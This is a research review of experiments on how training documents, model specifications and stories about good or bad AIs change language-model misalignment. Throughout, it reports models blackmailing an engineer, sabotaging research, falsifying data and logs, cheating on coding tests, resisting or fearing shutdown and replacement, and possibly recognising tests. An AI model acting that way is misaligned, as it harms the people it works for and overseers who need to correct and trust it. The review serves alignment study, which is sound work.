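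The email test differs from the training conversations in format, because the agent uses tools, reads long messages and has to discover the threat for itself. The subject matter is much more similar. Training on a specification about fear of being shut down is close to training on how to behave in this test, so the result is weaker evidence about how the model would handle dilemmas that the specification doesn't discuss.

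The advantage of the documents also depended on the amount of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens. The models with documents did better at every size, and with them Qwen2.5-32B needed only about a fortieth as many conversations to reach a similar result. But as the number of conversations with written reasoning grew, Qwen3-32B without the documents caught up, and both versions approached zero harmful actions. The documents may stop mattering after enough training on reasoning, or the test may have become too easy to reveal a difference. Li and colleagues ran this comparison with only one seed.

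Contrary examples weakened the effect of training here as well. Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the conversations with answers that went against the specification and retrained Qwen2.5-32B. The rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them. When 20% of the conversations were contrary, the rate with the documents returned to the original 67%. Qwen3-32B returned to its original rate only when 80% were contrary.

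This is more troubling than the result with the trading crews, where nearly all the examples fitted both aims. Here, 98% of the conversations actively supported the specification, and a sensible learner should have treated the other 2% as mistakes. The documents still provided some protection at every proportion up to that point. Li and colleagues had reported a flatter curve for Qwen2.5-32B in a similar experiment, but it began at about 50% harmful actions, which doesn't match the 5% in their main result.

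### Rules, reasons and more rules

Developers disagree about how much a specification should explain. OpenAI's relies more on explicit rules, while Anthropic's constitution relies more on values and judgement. Supporters of explaining argue that a model given the reason for a rule can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't mention. Supporters of rules argue that values are vague, so a model could interpret them to suit itself, and that more detailed rules would cover more cases.

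Li and colleagues compared three specifications built on the same five rules:

- The first states the rules and what they require, without further explanation.
- The second adds the values and motives behind each rule.
- The third breaks each rule into many subrules and is as long as the second.

They trained the Qwen models on documents and conversations generated from each specification, with the same number of training tokens for each. Both longer specifications led to fewer harmful actions than the bare rules.

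Training on reasons had a clearer advantage over training on subrules in reducing misuse of the rules. Some models trained on the rules alone misused their own safety policies to justify harmful actions. Li and colleagues found this in 20% of cases with Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 12% after training on subrules and 2% after training on reasons. With Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

This is the most direct evidence so far that explanations have an effect that extra detail doesn't. The specifications with reasons and with subrules are the same length, so the amount of text can't explain the difference. But Li and colleagues describe the misuse of policies as a fault that the bare rules introduced, and they identified it by reading the models' reasoning. A category found that way may exaggerate how badly the bare rules performed. They also compared only one specification of each kind,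 so better subrules or worse reasons might have reversed the ranking.

Stating reasons also adds content to the training text. A passage on why a model shouldn't fear replacement gives the model an argument it can repeat when it faces replacement, and a list of subrules might not contain that argument. A stricter test would compare good reasons with bad ones for the same rules. If a model behaved just as well after learning that it should accept replacement because of a superstition, the quality of the argument would not matter.

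Training on documents about a charter can modestly improve how often a model follows rules missing from its fine-tuning examples. In one experiment by Baines and colleagues, five of the charter's seven clauses appeared in the fine-tuning examples, and the other two appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank in both models when the documents described the two clauses without working through an example.

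### Refusals with and without ethical reasoning

A developer can also put the reasons in the example answers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4, which it had pre-trained before publishing the agentic misalignment test. They measured the average rate of misaligned actions in three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

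They first generated thousands of scenarios similar to the test, each with an unethical way for the assistant to achieve its goal. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't take it, and fine-tuned Claude on those. They also tried adding system prompts while generating the answers and removing them before training. The best prompt described an assistant that opposes deception, works openly within the rules and leaves final decisions to humans. With this prompt, the answers discussed the ethics of the situation more often.

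| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Every transcript in the first two datasets shows the assistant refusing to do something unethical, so the difference between 15% and 3% has to come from the rest of the answer. The number of examples doesn't explain it, because the results were similar when Kutasov and colleagues cut several of the datasets to exactly 8,000 transcripts. The model's hidden reasoning doesn't explain it either, because they turned it off. By "reasoning" they mean the explanation in the visible answer.

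It is less clear that the *reasons* made the difference, because the published excerpts show that plain refusals contain reasons too. In one, an assistant that assesses damage to fishing vessels considers sabotaging a rival system. It refuses because sabotage "would compromise my integrity", but spends most of the answer on the rival's failures and its own goals. In the excerpt from the other dataset, an assistant that could falsify performance data also refuses, then plans to record the situation openly, object to the unfair measure and go through the proper channels.

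The second answer contains more ethical reasoning and less pleading, but it also demonstrates a better course of action. The system prompt included instructions for both that conduct and careful thought. A model trained on ten thousand such answers may have learned to report problems and defer to people. If so, it would have little need for blackmail, whether or not it had learned why blackmail is wrong.

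### Advice on other people's dilemmas

In the most efficient dataset, which contained no scenarios like the test, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one published example, the user is a security architect at a power grid, where staff must approve any automated defence that affects more than 10% of the network's capacity. Attacks are getting faster, and the architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20 or 25%. Claude declines to choose a number because it doesn't know the grid well enough and the decision should involve other people. It then suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the automated system more authority.

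Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of refusals with ethical reasoning. The model trained on advice also scored best overall for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of situations. This is much better evidence of a general change than a low score on scenarios that resemble the training data. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

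Kutasov and colleagues think the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. Their own ablation complicates this. They produced the dataset in several steps, two of which were rewrites:

1. Claude drafted a dilemma based on one part of the constitution.
2. Claude revised the user's message to improve its quality.
3. Claude answered it under a system prompt that encouraged agreement with the constitution.
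4. Claude reread the conversation beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it as well as possible.

Omitting the second step raised the rate of misaligned actions to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Omitting the fourth raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no training.

The answers from the third step were also advice on ethical dilemmas, and Claude had written them under instructions to follow the constitution. They very probably contained reasons, yet training on them achieved almost nothing. Including reasons in the answer is therefore not enough, and the rewrite must have changed something else that mattered. It may have improved the reasons, corrected bad advice, made the answers more cautious or removed a stylistic habit. The ablation can't show which of these changes mattered, because the rewrite could make all of them at once.

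Google DeepMind adapted the methods of both Anthropic studies to its own model, Gemini 3 Flash. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that one early dataset contained many examples in which the assistant asked a user to clarify an unclear request. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but together they taught an unwanted habit. Rewriting the answers in a dataset can remove such a pattern or introduce a new one, and someone reading the answers one at a time wouldn't notice either change.

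To isolate the effect of reasons, an experimenter could compare a set of rewritten answers with two altered copies. One copy would keep each recommendation but drop the reasons for it. The other would replace the reasons with equally long and well-written remarks on the practical details of the case. If only the original set made the model behave better in the email test, the reasons would be the best explanation. If all three sets did, the good recommendations would explain the improvement. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, and nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the company's comparison of refusals.

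The published test may no longer be much use for such work. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), researchers replicated the test's blackmail and espionage scenarios with four newer models, and none took the harmful action. They concluded that current models routinely refuse these scenarios because the scenarios have been public for so long, and called for harder, less familiar ones. Anthropic did find concerning behaviour when it explored a broad range of new simulated workplaces in a follow-up to its original study.

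### The same text as a document or a conversation

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether it matters if a model learns about its constitution from documents or from chat. They took several sets of documents about Claude. Some presented a trait as what Anthropic wants, others as what Claude tends to do, and others as Claude's own preference. They turned each document into a conversation by having Claude write a user's question, with a lightly rephrased version of the document as the answer. They then trained separate models on the documents and on the conversations.

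This changes little besides the format, because the assistant's reply contains nearly the same text as the document. Models trained on documents, whatever the type, recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than the model trained on conversations. They did only slightly better on open questions about values.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns most of its facts from documents during pre-training, and so tends to treat documents as a source of information. Conversations mostly teach it how the assistant behaves. A model trained on answers full of unfamiliar claims about Claude might learn that the claims are true, or it might learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about this topic. The second lesson would explain the larger number of invented answers. This account is plausible, but Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand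 the difference.

Other comparisons of the two formats are harder to interpret. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compared training on documents that favour animal welfare with training on questions and answers with similar content. The researchers trained the question-and-answer model only on the assistant's replies, which were short, so it learned from about 0.19 million relevant tokens, while the document model learned from 5.12 million. This 27-fold difference in quantity could easily hide an effect of format or be mistaken for one.

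A model can also remember a specification without acting on it. Google DeepMind found that documents taught Gemini to list its intended traits much better than chat examples did, but the first models trained this way didn't reliably show those traits in conversation. Chat examples of advice on difficult situations worked better for changing behaviour, and improved the results on all four safety tests, including a version of the email test. Documents improved the results on most of the tests, often adding to the gain from chat examples, but only after weeks of failed attempts that damaged the model's other abilities. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a related method, based on fictional scenarios instead of a specification.

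Google DeepMind's results are the closest to a replication by another developer, and they support combining documents with good example answers. The team made sure that each document explained why the model's action fitted the trait, and lists this among the changes that seemed to help. But the results are weaker evidence about the effect of these explanations, because the team didn't train a model on the same documents without them.

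## Stories about good and bad AI systems

Fiction about AI is full of machines that turn on their makers, and research papers describe in detail how a model might deceive its developers or resist being shut down. Language models train on both, and developers then tell them that they are AIs. A model that has learned to associate AIs with bad behaviour might therefore behave badly itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, after a March 2025 essay by Alex Turner.

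The idea soon had sceptics. *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, an essay that traces the idea's history, mentions a reply titled "We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy" by Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

Three teams have since tested whether text about AI systems changes how a model behaves, and their results seem to conflict. All three varied what the AI in the text does. A report of an AI that accepts being shut down describes different events from a report of one that copies itself to another server, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of wording. They are still relevant to framing, because if changing the events has no lasting effect on a model, changing only the wording probably has none either.

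### Four models trained from scratch

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, at a cost of about $35,000 each, on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The four main models differed in what the text contained about AI:

- The baseline model trained on ordinary text.
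- The filtered model trained on text from which the researchers had removed most discussion of AI.
- The bad-AI model trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AIs choose a misaligned action.
- The good-AI model trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AIs choose an aligned action.

The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the text in the last two models.

The researchers created the test first and then based the documents on it. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety, and had it write 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' goals, or make it secretly loyal to the model's own values.

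For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, other language models then wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation does the right thing and about 2,800 in which it doesn't. They wrote none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks. The documents took the form of research papers, news reports, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

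| Model | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Bad-AI | 51% | 40% |
| Good-AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good AI had by far the largest effect, which was just as clear on questions the documents didn't cover. The documents about bad AI had a small effect on the questions they covered and no effect on the others.

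Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered training data contained very few examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation, so the model had no guidance on how to act in one. Many of the good-AI documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, and they explain why. Some of their effect may therefore come from those reasons, as with documents about a model specification.

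### Scores close to chance

With two options, a model that guesses will choose the misaligned one 50% of the time. So will a model that always picks the first option, because the researchers asked every question in both orders. The baseline's 45% is not far from that. Suppose a model guessed on 80% of the questions and chose the misaligned action on a quarter of the rest. Its score would be

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45

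The baseline model may therefore have had only a weak expectation of how an AI behaves, rather than a negative one. It modestly favoured one position in the list, more than the other models did. If its expectation was weak, the good-AI documents mostly taught a model what to do in situations where it had had no clear preference.

The bad-AI model's 51% is poor evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment, because guessing would produce the same figure. A variant of the experiment provides much better evidence. Tice and colleagues trained the finished baseline on another billion tokens, half of them from bad-AI documents. Its share of misaligned choices rose to 73.5% on questions with matching documents and 67.9% on the others, both well above what guessing would produce.

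The filtered model's scores support a different claim, that ordinary web text makes models slightly worse. But the filter removed much more than stories about evil machines. It dropped any document that named OpenAI or used common technical terms such as "large language models", and any that mentioned a robot or an AI together with a word such as "dangerous". In total, it removed 9.3% of the pre-training text, including a report of a public meeting about the ethics of military AI and a podcast in which the guest imagined war with an equally intelligent species. The comparison can't show which of the removed texts affected the scores, or whether the negative ones did.

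The researchers trained each model only once, probably because each cost $35,000. Their error bars show variation across eight ways of laying out the question, not across training runs.

The questions without documents are also similar to the rest, since Claude wrote both sets in the same two-option format and about the same sort of dilemma. In the LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one reader guessed that much of the effect came from how close the test questions were to the documents. The 6% on textbook questions shows that the effect isn't limited to the dilemmas in the documents, but it is weak evidence of how a model would behave when writing code or answering someone's email.

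### After post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all their models the same post-training. They fine-tuned the models on 2.15 million example conversations, then applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, on about 270,000 pairs. Both stages included safety examples, but these were mostly about refusing harmful requests, not about AIs that deceive people or seek power.

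The table shows misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents. "Midtraining" means the documents appeared only in the last tenth of base-model training, and "end" means they appeared only in the extra billion tokens. The last column shows results with a system prompt describing the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

| Documents | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, with system prompt |
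|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| None (filtered) | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Bad AIs, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Bad AIs, midtraining | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Bad AIs, end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |
| Good AIs, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Good AIs, midtraining | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Good AIs, end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

The good-AI documents still made a large difference. They also worked well when added only at the end of training, with about a tenth as many tokens as when they were included throughout. Developers can therefore add such documents to a base model they already have.

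Surprisingly, the model trained on bad-AI documents throughout ended up below the baseline, at 26.9% against 34.9%. Tice and colleagues point to earlier research in which models that had seen undesirable text early were easier to steer away from it later. A model that clearly represents what a deceptive AI is may be easier to train not to act like one.

This may be right, but there is little evidence for it. The models that saw bad-AI documents late went through the same post-training and stayed about 10 points above the baseline, so a clear idea of a deceptive AI can't be enough. The odd model had also behaved unexpectedly earlier, when its misaligned choices fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining even though the share of bad-AI documents hadn't changed. The researchers found no obvious error in their setup that would explain this. One puzzling run isn't enough reason to start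 adding stories about deceptive AI to a training corpus.

OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size, does better than the good-AI model on most capability benchmarks and was trained without the good-AI documents. On the same test, it made misaligned choices 17.3% of the time without a system prompt and 7.7% with one, compared with 13.2% and 9.3% for the good-AI model. Better ordinary training seems to lead to about as few misaligned choices as the good-AI documents do, at least on this test.

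The documents reduced capability only slightly, with average benchmark scores 2 to 4 points below the baseline's. Their effect was also fairly narrow. On a general personality questionnaire, the base models differed only slightly in traits such as agreeableness, and post-training removed most of the differences in darker traits such as narcissism.

Tice and colleagues tried two kinds of further fine-tuning to see whether the effect would wear off. The first used 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, and the models kept roughly the scores they had after post-training. The second used bad medical, financial and sporting advice of the kind that causes emergent misalignment. All four models became broadly misaligned, and none resisted consistently better than the others. So the good-AI documents changed how a model behaves by default but didn't make it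 more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

Documents that break the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour may work better than stories about good AIs against the broad misalignment caused by reward hacking. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic eliminated this misalignment with such documents. They target the inference that spreads the misalignment, which a story about an AI nobly accepting its own shutdown does not address.

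### Long stories and short articles

Most of the successful documents resemble news reports or blog posts more than stories. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, with little success. One collection contained 5,219 out-of-copyright works rewritten to include a kind AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. Another contained 28,872 new stories about a virtuous being whose name was an invented token. Both collections did far worse than the synthetic articles when added during midtraining.

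The researchers offer two explanations. The articles describe exactly the kind of dilemma in the test, and they are dense, whereas most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other people. The rewritten classics average about 169,000 tokens each, the new stories about 12,000, and the synthetic articles about 740. If an AI makes one important choice in each text, the articles would contain more than 200 times as many such choices as the classics in the same number of training tokens.

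Separating the two explanations would take little work. One could summarise the same stories in 700 tokens each, keeping their low-stakes subjects, and train a model on the summaries. If the summaries worked no better than the full stories, length would not be the problem.

### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI tried the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of its 2025 reasoning model o4-mini. The company took a model that had finished ordinary pre-training and trained one copy on 230,000 good-AI documents and another on 230,000 bad-AI documents. Each set contained about 340 million tokens. A third copy received neither set.

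All three copies then learned to reason, first from example solutions and then through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers in mathematics, coding and other subjects. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents.

On the two-option questions from the original study, the copy trained on good-AI documents chose the aligned action most often and the copy trained on bad-AI documents least often, as expected, with the copy given no documents in between. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three copies chose the aligned action more often. The differences also shrank on the textbook questions.

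The order did not hold in the seven chat tests, which included compliance with OpenAI's own model specification, deception in conversations taken from ChatGPT, and a version of the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's agentic misalignment test. The good-AI and bad-AI copies scored about the same on five of the tests. The good-AI copy did better on blackmail, and the bad-AI copy did better on a benchmark about concern for people's long-term well-being.

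Both copies did at least as well on all seven tests as the copy trained without the documents. OpenAI suggests that the documents may help by making alignment a more prominent subject for the model, regardless of how the AI in them behaves. If so, it hardly matters whether that AI is good or bad, which would weaken the case for self-fulfilling misalignment. But this explanation would fit the odd result in which the bad-AI model ended below its baseline.

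But the third copy had no extra text, and any 340 million tokens of well-formed prose might have moved the scores a little. A fourth copy, trained on synthetic articles about volcanoes, would have shown whether the subject of AI made a difference. The poetry experiment also lacks a control of this kind.

Averaged over all the agent tests, the three copies didn't differ significantly either. Some of the tests were for covert rule-breaking, and others used coding problems that could be passed only by cheating. The good-AI copy behaved best in tests for collusion between agents and for falsifying logs, and worst in one that involved checking long documents.

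OpenAI calls these results preliminary and negative, and lists reasons they might not be conclusive. The amount of text may have been too small, and the effects of documents added earlier in training might last longer. Text about AI safety tests might also teach a model to recognise a test, in which case a better score would not mean better behaviour. This last concern applies equally to the studies that found large effects.

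### Anthropic's stories about admirable AIs

Kutasov and colleagues reached a far more optimistic conclusion with stories and documents about Claude's constitution. They had asked why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in the agentic misalignment test. They attribute this to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat and so didn't cover a model working alone with tools. They think that outside that training, the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about AIs in dramatic plots.

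In a test where the AI can sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name. Under another name, the model seems to have played an AI from a story instead of the character that safety training had shaped.

They therefore tried to change the stories. In the first experiment, they had a base model write fiction about a superintelligent AI that lives by the constitution. They trained another base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on general conversations. The trained model misbehaved significantly less in the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios than a model trained without the stories, although the stories weren't written to resemble those scenarios.

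The stories changed the model's behaviour even though they were plainly fictional. This would be expected if presenting a text as fiction has little effect on what models learn from it, as was the case when the claim that Ed Sheeran won a gold medal was labelled as fiction.

A later set of about 12,000 stories was meant to show good mental health. In these, the AI sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, while the narration describes its inner life. Many depict only a trying exchange with a user. Adding these stories, which total 30 million tokens, to the constitution documents cut blackmail and other misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

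The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on a large collection of constitution documents and stories. The two were used together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. In related runs, the rate kept falling as the collection grew, up to about 350 million tokens.

Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know what makes the stories work. Portraying psychological health may be essential, or any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough. The paper reports no comparison with stories about kind and ethical people or with ordinary short fiction, so it is also unclear whether the stories need to be about AIs.

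To test whether the gains last, the researchers prepared four versions of a model the size of Claude Haiku. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three trained first on constitution documents, then respectively on general conversations, examples of harmless behaviour, and answers about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmlessness. The benefits of the documents and of the good example answers lasted through this training, and the researchers think the documents and the reinforcement learning strengthened each other.

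This is good evidence that further safety training doesn't erase the effect, but it doesn't show whether the effect would survive reinforcement learning that rewards something other than safe behaviour. The researchers say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that encourages cheating.

They also found that, after training on the documents, a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. This matters for any method based on stories, because a model can learn a great deal about an admirable character without fully seeing itself as that character.

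### Why the three results differ

The experiments differ in nearly every respect that could matter.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Short texts about AIs facing the test's dilemmas | A selection of the same texts | Documents about Claude's constitution, and stories about admirable AIs |
| Amount | 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million if added late | 340 million tokens | From 14 million to about 350 million tokens |
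| Later training | Conversations and preferences, with some safety examples | Reasoning, with no safety training | General conversations, then harmlessness training in the persistence test |
| Model | 6.9 billion weights | About the size of o4-mini | Similar to Claude Haiku and Sonnet |
| Main tests | Two-option questions close to the documents | The same questions, then chat and agent tests | Simulated workplaces far from the documents |

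The findings of Tice and colleagues and OpenAI conflict less than their headlines suggest. Tice and colleagues tested their main claim only on two-option questions, and on those questions OpenAI found the same order with smaller gaps. OpenAI also found that the effect fades as the tests get further from the documents. This conflicts with Anthropic's results, which showed large gains even on distant tests.

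The amount of text can't explain that disagreement, because the two companies used similar amounts and Anthropic saw an effect with as little as 14 million tokens. More text also doesn't necessarily overcome later training that conflicts with it. When Baines and colleagues varied the amount of text about their trading charter from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, the mix of examples in the later fine-tuning changed the models' choices more than the amount of midtraining did.

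Size is hard to judge because neither company has published the number of weights in its models. The larger model in OpenAI's test may have had habits that were harder to change. However, the only model Baines and colleagues tried that midtraining didn't affect at any dose was the smallest, with 4 billion weights, so larger models aren't immune as a rule.

Later training is the most likely explanation. OpenAI's models were trained for a long time to solve problems, with no specific reward for good conduct. All three copies improved on six of the seven chat tests during that training, which would leave less room for the documents to make a difference. Anthropic's fall from 65% to 19% seems to describe models that had only general fine-tuning after the documents, and its persistence test used training that pushed in the same direction as the documents. The results from the trading crews give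 this explanation only mixed support. Reinforcement learning left the charter with little influence when it was done without written reasoning, but reduced that influence only slightly when it was done with written reasoning, which OpenAI's models also used.

The kind of document probably matters too. Each text that OpenAI used describes an invented AI in one predicament. Anthropic's texts describe a single character, with the name the model will later be given, in many situations, and spell out the reasoning. Google DeepMind also had some success with documents about its own model's traits, particularly when combined with example conversations. It may be easier for a model to take on one well-described character than to generalise from 230,000 invented ones.

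The two companies' results partly agree on blackmail, the only test both ran, where OpenAI's good-AI copy did clearly better than the other two. If OpenAI had published only that test, its results would seem to modestly confirm Anthropic's. Anthropic's results might look more mixed if it had run a wider set of agent tests, although scores on its automated assessment, which covers more than the three scenarios, also improved.

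A team could settle most of this by training one base model on Anthropic's kind of document and another on OpenAI's, then dividing each into copies that train only on reasoning and copies that also train on harmlessness. Nobody has published that experiment, and nobody appears to have repeated the original pre-training runs from scratch. A similar experiment may be coming. In *Announcing Geodesic Research*, the organisation behind the original study says it is training midtrained versions of large open models with reinforcement learning on agent tasks, to see how well the models resist misalignment.

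### Bad conduct with an explanation attached

Later work from the same organisation suggests that depictions of bad AIs don't always teach models to be bad. O'Brien and colleagues wrote synthetic documents about a "quarantine" mode that are full of misbehaving AIs, yet models trained on them ended up less misaligned after fine-tuning on dangerous advice. This was true even of a set that wasn't about dangerous advice, in which the AIs deceive people and protect themselves from shutdown.

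Those documents attribute the misconduct to the special mode, which the bad-AI documents in the earlier study didn't do. The two studies differ in too many other ways to compare directly, including a 17-fold difference in model size. Still, they suggest that the cause a text gives for an AI's behaviour can matter as much as the behaviour itself. Giving a cause is also much closer to framing than describing the behaviour is.

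Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, came closer still by leaving the original text unchanged. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, and appended a moral reflection of at most 128 tokens, in the voice of the assistant, to 10% of the documents. For example, an account of a fraud would be followed by the assistant's comments on what was wrong with the fraud.

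After identical fine-tuning, attempts to trick the model into giving harmful help succeeded 1.7% of the time on average, 63% less often than for a model trained without the reflections (an implied rate of about 4.6%). Removing harmful documents instead, which made up about 5% of the text, brought no clear gain. This agrees with the finding that documents about good AI systems do more than filtering.

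This result is compatible with the experiments in which warnings around a false story had almost no effect. In those experiments, a model trained on a warning about a false Ed Sheeran story had to apply the warning to a fact in a conversation where the warning was absent. A model trained on the assistant's reflections has an easier task, because it only has to keep talking like the assistant it has been predicting.

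The numbers are small, and some of the confidence intervals overlap. Adding the reflections from the start rather than only in midtraining made no reliable difference. It is also unclear whether the moral content caused the results. In replies to readers, the researchers note that web text is often so poor that adding any good synthetic text should help a model. Neutral comments of the same length, such as summaries, would make a fair comparison. A full paper with larger models followed in August 2026.

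None of these experiments keeps an AI's actions fixed and changes only the words that describe them. A new experiment could do this with the existing documents in which an AI accepts being replaced. A language model would write two versions of each document, one in which the AI is loyal and steps aside with good grace, and one in which it is obedient and submits to being switched off. If two models, each trained on one set of versions, behaved differently when someone threatened to replace them, the difference would come from the wording, because the AI does the same thing in both sets.

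## Comparing the experiments and their measurement problems

The eight cases differ in the frame they tested, the size of the models and how much they changed besides framing. The table covers the main comparison in each. Developers of commercial models don't publish model sizes, so "largest" is partly a guess.

| Case | Held constant | Varied | Training stage | Largest model | Effect far from the training data |
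|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bird names | Species and questions | Names of the birds | Fine-tuning | GPT-4.1 | Yes, 19th-century answers on other subjects |
| Labels on false stories | The story | Warnings around it | Fine-tuning | Kimi K2.5 | Almost no effect at any distance |
| Purpose of insecure code | The assistant's replies | The request before them | Fine-tuning, later RL | GPT-4.1 | Yes, far less misalignment, except on prompts like the training data |
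| Goblin metaphors | Nothing by design | A reward for playful style | RL, then fine-tuning | GPT-5.5 | The words spread, but values are untested |
| Poems and masked metaphors | The bad advice, roughly | Poems beforehand, or which words the masks cover | Continued pre-training, fine-tuning | Qwen3-32B | Yes, but small in 8B models |
| Ten features of wording | Topic and length | One feature, often with some facts | Fine-tuning | Mistral-7B | Untested beyond animal welfare |
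| Stated reasons | The fine-tuning examples | Reasons in earlier documents | Midtraining | GLM-4.5-Air | Mixed, with many failed repeats |
| Stories about AI systems | Ordinary text and later training | What the AIs do | Pre-training, midtraining | About the size of o4-mini or Claude Sonnet | Disputed between OpenAI and Anthropic |

The experiments on bird names, labels and the purpose of insecure code come close to varying framing alone. The goblin case also concerns framing, but OpenAI had no comparison model. The experiments on metaphors, the ten features and stated reasons vary both framing and content. In Anthropic's cheese experiment, for example, a document that explains a taste for cream cheese by its price also promotes cheap things in general. The experiments with stories about AI systems vary content, because the good and bad AIs do different things.

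The effect of framing differed in size across the three cleanest comparisons. Training on old names for birds changed a model's answers on unrelated subjects, while paragraphs of warning had almost no effect. So the claim that models absorb the framing of their training text is too simple, even if the measurements are sound.

### Meaning and controls

Changing wording without changing meaning is hard. Masks deleted advice along with metaphors, and the passages about severe harm to animals added injuries. An experiment with this problem can still find a real effect, but the changed facts may have caused it rather than the changed wording.

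The comparison model also needs an equal amount of training text. The comparison models in the main poetry experiment received none. A follow-up with masked poems came closer to an equal amount and still produced around half of the rise in misalignment, so extra training may explain part of the effect. CaML's *Our Research*, a page from Brazilek's organisation, describes a better comparison, in which one model trained on documents about animal welfare and another on matched documents about urban density. The first scored 11 percentage points higher on a benchmark about harm to animals. The urban density documents control for the effect of extra training. This comparison can't separate framing from content because the two sets cover different subjects, but a framing experiment could easily add the urban density documents as a third condition.

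### Graders and tests

Hu and colleagues graded their results with the original version of the model they had fine-tuned. A grader that makes the same mistakes about both trained models mostly blurs the difference between them. Unequal mistakes can create a difference. Suppose both models misbehave in 30% of answers, and the grader wrongly condemns 3% of the good answers from one model and 11% from the other. The measured rates are then

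0.30 + 0.70 × 0.03 ≈ 32.1%

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.11 ≈ 37.7%

and a gap of 5.6 points has appeared from nothing. Those error rates are close to the ones Hu and colleagues found when they checked their grader by hand, although in their case the error worked against the result they reported.

A different weakness of multiple-choice tests is that they can resemble the training text. Tice and colleagues wrote their questions first and generated documents from them, so a model could do well by recalling what AIs do in that kind of dilemma. Scores can also be too close to the maximum to show further improvement. The models that Brazilek and Dunn fine-tuned already chose the pro-welfare answer nearly every time, so the researchers relied on the gap in probability between the answers. That's sensible, but the gap can shrink a good deal without changing any of the model's answers.

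Finally, a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI raised this concern about its own experiment with stories, and it applies to experiments on framing too. If one version of the training text discusses tests more than the other, the trained models could differ only in how well they recognise tests.

### Few seeds and many tests

With only one training run per condition, we can't tell how much of a difference between conditions comes from chance in the training. Hu and colleagues report no repeated seeds, and Tice and colleagues trained each model once. Brazilek and Dunn used five seeds per condition, but they ran many tests, which makes false positives more likely.

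Ten features on two models make 20 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, a test of a feature that does nothing still comes out significant one time in twenty. If none of the features did anything, the expected number of false positives would be

20 × 0.05 = 1

and, if the tests were independent, the chance of getting at least one would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

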